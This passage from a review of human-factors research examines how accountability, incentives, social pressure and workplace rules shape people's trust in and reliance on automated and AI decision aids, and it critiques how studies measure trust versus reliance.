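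The organizational setting consists of the rules, colleagues and consequences around a person at work. Hoff and Bashir include it among the external influences on trust. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats organizations as one of three sources of automation bias, along with users and technical design. Experimenters can't easily vary a whole organization, but they can vary who is accountable for a result, whether people work alone or in pairs, what others seem to expect and whether participants may refuse the aid.

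### Answering for the result

People are accountable when they expect to have to justify a decision to someone who may judge them for it. An accountable operator might check an alarm more carefully so that she can justify her response. Or she might obey it without checking, if her manager is likely to accept "the alarm went off" as a good reason.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick varied what people were accountable for while working with an automated aid. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

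In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of highly automated aircraft fly test scenarios and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to performance. Pilots may already feel so accountable that an extra demand adds little. Still, the pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern afterwards and had not created the feeling, so it may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more.

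Accountability may matter more when the aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the poorer aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. The accountable students may have stopped following bad advice or searched harder themselves.

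People can be careful and still share work with a machine. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources alongside an AI agent, and those who expected to justify their strategy shared more with it.

### Advice that is easy to defend

In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) wanted to know how managers use advice when outsiders will scrutinize the result. They tested this with online workers rather than managers, asking 410 of them to imagine that they owned a house. Half estimated its value to decide whether to sell it, and half estimated it for a loan application that a lender would review. Participants then saw an estimate 6% below their own, from either an estate agent or an algorithm, and could revise theirs. Some also read that 90% of the adviser's estimates were accurate.

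The table shows the average weight of advice. The figures for an agent's advice on a sale are estimates calculated from the published averages for both advisers combined.

| Adviser and purpose | No accuracy rate given | 90% accuracy rate given |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, sale | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, loan application | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Estate agent, sale | about 0.57 | about 0.67 |
| Estate agent, loan application | 0.58 | 0.79 |

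When participants had no accuracy rate to go on, they gave the algorithm's advice much more weight for the loan application than for the sale. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people value objectivity when they report to others and regard algorithms as objective. Caution seems a less likely explanation. The advice was always lower than the participant's own estimate, so borrowers worried about overstating the value might have moved towards it. But they should then have moved just as much towards the agent's advice, which got almost no more weight for the loan than for the sale.

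They tested this with another 101 people, who could choose either adviser for the loan application. Of those told to be objective, 54% chose the algorithm, compared with 37% of those told to be accurate. This difference falls just short of significance on a standard two-sided test. Participants also thought the human was more prone to bias and the algorithm more prone to error.

Someone might therefore choose an algorithm because the choice looks fair, even if she suspects its answer is wrong. Whether that counts as trust under Lee and See's definition depends on her goal. She could trust the algorithm to protect her from criticism without trusting it to value the house accurately.

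Telling participants about the 90% accuracy rate increased the weight they gave to advice in every case except the algorithm's advice on the loan application. Aghazadeh and colleagues argue that accountable people think harder about the 10% of cases where the advice is wrong and are less forgiving of a machine's errors than of a person's. This pattern is only just significant (two-sided p ≈ 0.047), and reliance on the algorithm for the loan application was already high, which left less room for an increase. The loan application also created little extra pressure. Participants rated their concern about justifying the advice at 3.82 out of 7, compared with 3.44 for the sale.

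Managers may not fairly judge an operator's choice to follow or overrule automation. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that outside observers may blame users for bad outcomes even when the users were right to trust a system much better than themselves. Operators who expect such blame have a reason to overrule a reliable alarm. If their manager accepts the alarm as an excuse, they have a reason to follow it even when it is unreliable.

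### Working in pairs

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested whether a second person catches some of what the first one misses. In the study, 48 students working alone and 48 pairs flew a simulated aircraft with an aid that failed to flag six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could err and that their gauges and map were always right. In each pair, the pilot worked the controls while the co-pilot helped to monitor the gauges and map and solved multiplication problems.

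On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unflagged events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If a student working alone misses 31% of events, two students watching independently should both miss only about 10% (0.31²), or 0.6 of the six events. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment should have detected a drop that large.

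The partners probably did not watch independently. Each may have left the job to the other (social loafing), or both may have left it to the aid. The co-pilots may also have been too busy with their arithmetic to watch. Skitka's report has no record of where people looked and no trust ratings for the two kinds of crew, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

In the same experiment, telling students that they must verify every instruction did not reliably reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. Training that explained the typical errors people make with automation reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 with ordinary training to 2.59, but it did not help them notice unflagged events.

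A parallel NASA study found that automation bias also persisted among pairs of professional pilots. It did not test solo pilots, so any comparison with them depends on separate experiments.

People can also share responsibility with the machine. In another of Skitka's experiments, 39 students worked alone with the aid and later rated how far it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility". Students who gave higher ratings tended to have followed more of its wrong instructions (correlation 0.66) and missed more events it didn't flag (0.44). Because they gave the ratings afterwards, some may have been rationalizing their mistakes rather than reporting what caused them.

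### Money at stake

Employers can tie pay, as well as blame, to results. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their answer. Some received fixed pay. Others started with a possible bonus and lost part of it for each mistake, either 80 cents from a $2 bonus or 10 cents from a $1 bonus.

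In the first experiment, with 85 workers, those facing the larger loss were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right (p = 0.008). But the effect size was only 0.023, meaning that a random result from the high-stakes group would be better than one from the other group only 2.3 percentage points more often than it would be worse. A difference this small would not normally be significant with 85 people, so the test probably counted each decision separately, even though decisions by the same person are not independent.

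The pressure did not improve accuracy, which was 49% with a bonus at risk and 48% with fixed pay, about the same as guessing. When the possible loss was only 10 cents, workers were slightly worse at resisting wrong advice than those on fixed pay. In a second experiment, 76 workers also saw explanations of the AI's advice, and the larger possible loss had no significant benefit. Haduong and Smith did not measure trust, and they rejected about 75% of submissions, partly because workers failed attention checks. The paper's subtitle, *Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*, overstates these results.

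Two later papers link incentives more clearly to greater use of algorithms. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, describes both. Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that people estimating Airbnb prices relied more on an algorithm's advice when their pay depended on their performance or rank. Bockstedt and Buckman (2025) found that people preferred human help when pay was framed as a reward for doing well, but became more open to an AI's help when it was framed as a loss for doing badly.

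According to the overview, the main outcome in both papers is what people chose or how far they followed advice. Incentives could increase reliance by making people more eager to get the right answer, without changing their opinion of the machine. Incentives can also affect trust, as payment did in McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment.

### Disagreeing with the machine

People sometimes go along with others even when they can see that the others are wrong. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer, and many gave that answer too. Psychologists distinguish two reasons for conforming. People may think the others probably know better (informational influence), or they may want to avoid the discomfort or disapproval that comes with disagreeing (normative influence).

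In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) argue that both can operate when the advice comes from an AI. In four studies, 1,445 online workers did simple image-classification tasks with AI recommendations, some of which were wrong. Many workers followed wrong recommendations, although people could do the tasks perfectly without help. An earlier paper on the research, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, reports three studies with 1,085 workers, who followed wrong advice in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks.

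The tasks were so easy that workers had little reason to think the AI could detect something they could not. Liel and Zalmanson propose that people are reluctant to contradict algorithms at work because they see them as legitimate. In their data, workers' discomfort about disagreeing with the AI statistically accounted for part of the conformity. If they are right, people may rely on a machine whose answer they do not believe. None of the four routes fully covers this case, because disagreeing becomes socially harder while the effort of checking stays the same.

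However, the discomfort is only partial evidence for a norm. Someone who suspects the AI is right would also feel uneasy about contradicting it, so the ratings may include some informational influence. Workers could also have copied the answer already on the screen to save effort. They conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life, which fits both the effort explanation and the normative one.

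Online workers also depend on employers who can reject their work. Aghazadeh and colleagues, for example, accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 99%. A worker may copy an AI's answer because she assumes the employer who supplied it wants that answer. This would still be an effect of the organizational setting, but caused by fear of losing work rather than respect for algorithms. An experimenter could test this explanation by guaranteeing approval and making some answers anonymous.

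Colleagues may influence people in the field too. Liu and colleagues (2023), whose study the *Management Science* overview also describes, found that drivers on a ride-sharing platform were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice on where to go if other drivers' actions contradicted it. They may have wanted to do what their peers did, but other drivers' movements are also useful evidence of where passengers are.

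### Freedom to decline

Reliance is evidence of trust only if people could have done something else. If a hospital requires every doctor to open an AI's report before signing off a scan, doctors who distrust the AI will open its reports as often as those who trust it, so use cannot correlate with trust.

In many jobs, people may refuse an aid but pay a price for it, like our operator with her paperwork. The earlier curve for the trust–self-confidence gap can include this price as an extra term, c, for the pressure to use the automation:

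P(use) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + b(T − S)))

The table uses the same invented value of b as before (0.8), along with invented values of c.

| Pressure to use the automation | Gap of −2 | Gap of 0 | Gap of +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0) | 17% | 50% | 83% |
| Moderate (c = 2) | 60% | 88% | 97% |
| Strong (c = 4) | 92% | 98% | 99.6% |

Without pressure, a person with a gap of +2 is 66 percentage points more likely to use the automation than a person with a gap of −2. Under strong pressure, the difference is only 8 points, so a high rate of use is very weak evidence of trust. Counting how often staff use an AI tool has the same problem, because staff can raise the count by giving the tool tasks they don't need help with and ignoring the answers.

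People can lack a real choice about using automation even when no rule requires it. Ma and colleagues describe a designer who was uncomfortable but could not have done the work without the AI agent.

The choices people make within a rule can be more informative about their trust than whether they follow it. An operator who must stop a pump at every alarm can still decide whether to read the gauges first, and a doctor who must open the AI's report can decide whether to change a diagnosis. Confidential trust ratings would also help, since staff may not want to tell an employer that they distrust a system it has just bought.

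People who are free to decline automation do not necessarily use it in line with their trust. The Army aviators' trust ratings did not predict their use of optional automation. Ranes and colleagues also found that switching the automation on without a prompt was more strongly associated with longer use than switching it on after a prompt (coefficients of 0.31 and 0.19). People may stick with their own choices for longer, but prompts appeared only when a task was going badly, so the two kinds of use began in different circumstances.

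Giving people more control can also make them more willing to use an algorithm, according to earlier research cited in the *Management Science* overview. In a field experiment with the sales force of a multinational pharmaceutical company, Krakowski and colleagues (2025) adapted decision-making authority, work procedures, training and incentives to suit salespeople's ways of thinking. AI improved sales performance when it was introduced with these changes, but could worsen it without them. The overview reports effects on performance rather than trust, and does not separate the effect of authority from that of the other three changes.

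Other workplace evidence consists of qualitative accounts or commentary. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that productivity targets and approval from superiors lead workers to accept AI output routinely instead of scrutinizing it. This is plausible, but the article does not measure what workers do under such targets.

Recruiting News Network's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* describes a study of two companies. At a bank, officers had to answer for AI decisions, and customers said the officers seemed confused by follow-up questions. Some customers left for a competitor. Officers who pass on a decision because their job requires it may not trust the system that made it. At a consumer goods company, recruiters enthusiastically adopted a tool that predicted how suitable candidates were. Their enthusiasm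 is better evidence of a favourable attitude, but it does not show how often they checked the tool's predictions.

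## Do these conditions change trust or only reliance?

An employer can make people rely on a machine they distrust. Tiredness, a deadline or a ringing phone might also change how much people rely on a machine without changing how much they trust it. Three hypotheses describe how such a condition could affect trust and reliance, and each predicts different results.

### Mediation, direct effects and moderation

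In mediation, the condition changes trust, which then changes reliance. The trust route works this way, as does the exposure route once what the operator has seen changes her opinion of the automation. If mediation fully explains the condition's effect on reliance, trust ratings should change with the condition, and the condition should not affect reliance among people with the same level of trust.

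In a direct effect, a condition changes reliance without first changing trust, as in the comparison and cost routes. Reliance should then differ between conditions even among people who give the same trust ratings.

A condition moderates the link between trust and reliance when it changes how strongly trust affects reliance. On a quiet day, operators who trust the alarm might obey it while those who distrust it check the gauges. In a crisis, they might all do what the shift manager tells them, whatever they think of the alarm. If there is moderation, the difference in reliance between more and less trusting people should be larger in one condition than in the other.

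The curve from earlier sections can represent all three:

P(use) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + b(T − S)))

In mediation, the condition changes trust (T). In a direct effect, it changes self-confidence (S) or the pressure to use the automation (c). In moderation, it changes the weight b. The invented figures below are for two operators. One operator's trust is normally two points below her self-confidence, and the other's is two points above her own. On an ordinary day, b is 0.8 and c is zero.

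| | Use, operator with a gap of −2 | Use, operator with a gap of +2 | Average use | Rated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 17% | 83% | 50% | – |
| Mediation (trust rises by one point) | 31% | 92% | 61% | Up one point |
| Direct effect (c rises to 0.8) | 31% | 92% | 61% | No change |
| Moderation (b falls to 0.2) | 40% | 60% | 50% | No change |

Whether a condition changes reliance through trust (mediation) or directly, the behaviour here is the same, and only the trust ratings differ. If the condition instead changes how strongly trust affects reliance (moderation), average use may stay the same, and someone who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that the condition had no effect.

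More than one hypothesis can be true of the same condition. The part of an effect that passes through trust is roughly a product:

effect through trust = change in trust × change in reliance per point of trust

If a condition does not change trust, or if trust does not affect reliance, this part is zero.

### Trust and reliance across people

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured trust by questionnaire and also recorded behaviour. They call the average correlation between the two "quite low". Patton's dissertation from the year before reports 25 correlations, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71, and gives their weighted average as 0.15 in the results and 0.13 in the discussion. The discrepancy makes no practical difference, since the unweighted average is 0.15 and weighting by number of participants gives about 0.17.

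At a correlation of 0.15, trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance. If both follow a bell curve, a person who relies on automation more than average has a 55% chance of also trusting it more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The weighted average is less reliable than it looks. About half of the participants counted in the weighting come from one study by Chien and colleagues, whose five correlations seem to come from the same 360 people. Without that study, the average is 0.10. The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from only six people, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to nearly 1. The studies also used different questionnaires, and Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* that two trust scales do not measure the same thing.

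Trust was more closely related to monitoring. Patton reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and looking at the automation, so people who trusted it more tended to look at it less. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. But this average rests on three correlations, two from the same 35 people and one from a study of six. Patton left out a fourth correlation, of 0.35, because participants in that study had to click to see more information, which takes more effort than a glance. Including it weakens the average to −0.14. Monitoring is also a poor guide to trust when people are busy.

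The review also compared more and less reliable automation. According to Patton and Wickens, higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased dependence.

### One person over time

Trust may affect what each person does even when the correlation across people is weak. Suppose three operators rate their trust in a pump controller in each of two weeks.

| Operator | Trust, week 1 | Use, week 1 | Trust, week 2 | Use, week 2 |
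|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 60% | 6 | 80% |
| B | 5 | 40% | 7 | 60% |
| C | 6 | 60% | 8 | 80% |

In each week, the correlation between trust and use across the three operators is zero, and Operator B prefers working by hand. But each operator uses the controller 20 percentage points more when their trust rises by two points.

Something similar seems to have happened in Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurization plant. Patton lists three correlations from their 1992 work between operators' trust in the controllers and their use of them. Each is based on 18 people, and all are slightly negative (−0.17 to −0.23). But Lee and Moray's time-series equation, which follows the same operators from one period to the next, accounted for most of the variance in reliance. Trust was only one of its terms, but the contrast shows that the correlation across people reveals little about changes within a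 person.

The correlation can also be weaker when trust varies little among participants, which statisticians call restricted range. Participants in an experiment usually work with the same aid for about an hour, so they have similar experiences with it and probably form similar opinions of it. If the correlation is 0.5 among people in general, and participants' trust varies only half as much as other people's, the correlation in the experiment will be about 0.28.

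A questionnaire given at the end of a session measures trust at that point, whereas reliance is measured over the whole session. Someone who relied on the aid for 50 minutes and then saw it fail may report low trust, which weakens the correlation between the two. Late ratings can also strengthen the correlation, if people who followed the advice conclude that they must have trusted it. Pharmer and colleagues found unusually high correlations between trust and compliance in their ship-collision experiments (0.45 in one, and 0.59 and 0.67 for the two groups in the other). Participants rated their trust after the task, on a short questionnaire that also included a question about whether they had followed the advice, so some may have tried to give consistent answers.

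Compulsory use also weakens the correlation, because behaviour varies little when people have to use the automation. Like restricted range, this suggests that the real connection is stronger than the correlation of 0.15 indicates, but not how much stronger. Measuring the connection within individuals would require recording each person's trust and reliance repeatedly, which few researchers have done.

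### Trust as the link between reliability and behaviour

The best evidence for mediation comes from experiments that varied the automation itself. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) had 88 people fly a simulated aircraft while responding to a warning system. The system was right 90% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. Its errors were mainly false alarms for some participants and mainly misses for others. The false alarm rate affected whether people acted on alerts, and the miss rate affected whether they took silence as a sign that all was well.

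Trust explained part of the effect of false alarms on compliance, but it did not seem to explain the effect of misses on how people responded when the alarm was silent. In *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, a dissertation on the same experiment, Chancey (2016) argues that trust matters only when people face a noticeable choice and recognize that something is at risk. An alert forces the operator to decide what to do, but when the alarm is silent, she can carry on without deciding anything.

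The experiment also varied risk, a situational condition. Particular aspects of trust mediated the effects of false alarms only in the high-risk group. This is modest evidence that risk moderates the role of trust, and it fits Lee and See's definition of trust, which requires vulnerability. However, finding an effect in one group of 44 people and not in another does not by itself show that the groups differ.

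Other results are mixed. Yamani, in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, describes a newer experiment with the same asymmetry, in which trust explained the effect of errors on compliance but not on responses to silence. Cain (2016), in *Trust and Complacency in Cyber Security*, studied 101 students who supervised network intrusion detection software. The software's reliability affected both their trust and how often they opened the log files to check it, but Cain found no evidence that trust explained the change in checking. Chancey's earlier thesis, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* (2013), concluded that variables other than trust might better predict people's responses.

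Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people whether a pattern of squares was mostly blue or mostly orange, then showed them an aid's answer and let them change their own. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. The 80 people in the analysis rated their trust every ten trials, and their average rating did not reliably change in either group. But when they disagreed with the aid, they tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between the two trends was.

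Participants may have judged each recommendation separately. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and the aid's errors are unrelated to hers. If the aid is right half the time, it is right in only 30% of their disagreements. If it is always right, they disagree only when her first answer is wrong, which is probably when she feels least sure. She can therefore defer more often to a more accurate aid without forming a better opinion of it.

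Even where the statistics support mediation, they do not prove that trust caused the behaviour. The experimenters assigned the rate of false alarms but not trust, so annoyance at false alarms could both lower people's trust ratings and make them ignore alerts. The behaviour may also influence trust. Patton cites a 1989 suggestion by Thomas Sheridan that depending on automation raises trust, because people want to trust what they depend on.

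Most importantly, reliability is a property of the machine, so we can't assume these results apply to workload, fatigue or deadlines without testing that. Our waterworks operator learns something about her alarm from a false alarm, but not from a ringing phone. The experiment by Chancey and colleagues offers some evidence that compliance depends on trust, which may also hold while the phone is ringing, but it offers no evidence on whether the phone changes her trust.

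Daly's simulated air battle allows a rough test of whether task load affects reliance directly or through trust, because it varied both the load and information about the machine. With a light load, news of an attack on the system lowered trust by 1.18 points and acceptance of its advice by 40 percentage points. If the news affected acceptance only through trust, each point of trust corresponded to about 34 percentage points of acceptance. Among people who had read about the attack, those with the heavy load trusted the system 0.16 points less than those with the light load, which should have lowered acceptance by about 5 percentage points. Acceptance was instead 20 percentage points higher, an increase that would have required trust to rise by about 0.6 points. With ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed such a rise, but the averages show no sign of one, so a direct effect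 of load on acceptance is more likely.

### When trust governs reliance less

Hoff and Bashir propose a moderating effect, in which trust should affect reliance less when people cannot judge an aid's benefit or have little freedom to decide.

Holland's experiment and Patton's first ship-detection experiment both fit the part of the claim about judging the benefit. In Holland's experiment, trust and reliance diverged, and Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback they needed to tell how well they were doing. Neither experiment compared people who could judge the benefit with people who could not, so neither tests the claim.

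*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports that trust and reliance become more closely related as autonomous combat systems grow more complex and situations more novel. On Hoff and Bashir's account, the relationship should instead weaken, because people usually find it harder to judge the benefit of a complex system in a new situation.

The two views may concern different kinds of ignorance. An operator who cannot check whether a particular alarm is genuine has only her general opinion of the alarm system to go on, so her trust should matter more. An operator who does not know whether the system has helped her over the past year may have no settled opinion of it. Her trust rating of 6 out of 10 would then be close to a guess and unlikely to predict what she does. An experimenter could separate the two by independently varying feedback on individual cases and feedback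 on overall performance.

The claim about freedom to decide is true almost by definition when use is compulsory, but partial pressure is harder to interpret. In the earlier invented example, strong pressure nearly erased the difference in use between more and less trusting people, although the weight on trust (b) never changed. Researchers who saw the same pattern in a real study could wrongly conclude that pressure makes people disregard their trust, when people were still weighing it as before. They can check for this by comparing the odds of use instead of the percentages.

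Trust and reliance are not always closely related even when people are free to choose whether to use automation, as the Army aviators' use of optional automation showed. The relationship may depend more on whether the choice is noticeable than on the absence of rules, which would fit Chancey's argument. In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, for example, confidence in the AI predicted whether people asked for its advice much better than it predicted how closely they followed that advice.

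None of the experiments on workload, fatigue or deadlines was large enough to test moderation well. A study needs about 150 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a correlation of 0.1 in one condition and 0.4 in another. The warning-light experiment with a penalty had 40 people in total, and the one with tracking targets had 34.

### Studies that measure trust by reliance

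Many researchers infer trust from what people do rather than from questionnaires, and Patton names several papers that do this. The approach is appealing because behaviour is easy to record continuously and without interrupting anyone.

If a study counts reliance as trust, it cannot, by definition, find that a condition changed reliance without changing trust. Some definitions of reliance have the same result. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, defines reliance behaviour as the behaviour that results from the attitude of trust. On that definition, an operator who distrusts an alarm but obeys it because her manager insists is not relying on it.

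Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review how researchers measure people's use of AI advice. They separate perceived trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which researchers infer from behaviour, and argue for treating reliance as a separate construct. They point out that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. The term "demonstrated trust" is therefore unfortunate, because it suggests that people's behaviour shows how much they trust the system.

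Raees and Papangelis selected 22 studies from 729 search results for their review. All 22 measured behaviour in a way that took account of whether the AI was right, and 20 also collected people's own judgements. Raees and Papangelis also warn against using trust ratings in place of measures of behaviour, because the ratings do not show whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

Agreement with an aid is an especially poor measure, even of reliance. Suppose an operator and her alarm are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²) even if she never looks at the alarm. Most of the studies in the review therefore had people answer before they saw the advice, so that the researchers could see whether it changed their answers.

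Ranes and colleagues class the use of automation as "behavioral trust", but they also measured trust with questionnaires. On the behavioral measure alone, the link between workload and following prompts would have looked like evidence that workload raises trust. The questionnaire ratings do not support that interpretation.

Behaviour can reasonably indicate trust if nothing else that affects it has changed. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) accepts that researchers can often measure reliance, but warns that without careful consideration a behavioural measure of trust "may just measure reliance". Behaviour is least suitable as a measure of trust in experiments on situational conditions, because they deliberately change things that can affect behaviour directly.

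### The conditions compared

The table gives the balance of the evidence for each condition and names a study that measured both trust and reliance, if there is one. A firm result would need several studies that agree, enough participants, and random assignment to the condition. Patton reports another mixed result for competing tasks. In a 2019 study, Chien and colleagues found that people under a heavier task load trusted the automation more and acted on more of its alerts, but were less willing to assume that nothing was wrong when it gave no alert.

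| Condition | Did trust change? | Did reliance change? | Study that measured both | How firm is the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher self-confidence | Little or not at all | Fell | Lee and Moray | Fairly firm for optional automation, disputed for always-on aids |
| Expertise in the task | Mixed: lower among experienced dermatologists, higher among data scientists | Usually lower | Küper and colleagues | Moderate for reliance; experts also differ from novices in age and training |
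| Harder task | Hardly | Rose when the difficulty was easy to see | Patton | Moderate; earlier studies of optional automation found no change |
| Competing tasks | Mixed: fell, rose or stayed the same | Rose in some studies, no change in others | Daly | Weak for both |
| Better attentional control | No clear difference | Depended on the kind of error the aid made | Chen and Terrence | Weak; 24 students |
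| Fatigue | Not measured | Fell, in that people checked more | None | Weak; one experiment with a single night awake |
| Stress without a deadline | Rose | No clear change | McGuire and Bernkopf | Weak; one experiment with late ratings |
| Good mood | Rose in one experiment, no effect of emotions in a later one | No clear effect | The X-ray screening experiments | Weak |
| Time pressure | No clear change, or slightly lower | Rose in some experiments, mainly when advice came first | Rieger and colleagues | Moderate for reliance, weak for trust |
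| Accountability | Rarely measured | Mixed: fewer errors among students, no clear effect among pilots | None | Weak |
| Pay tied to results | Rose for the better of two AI partners | Rose in some studies | None that settles the question | Weak for trust, moderate for reliance |
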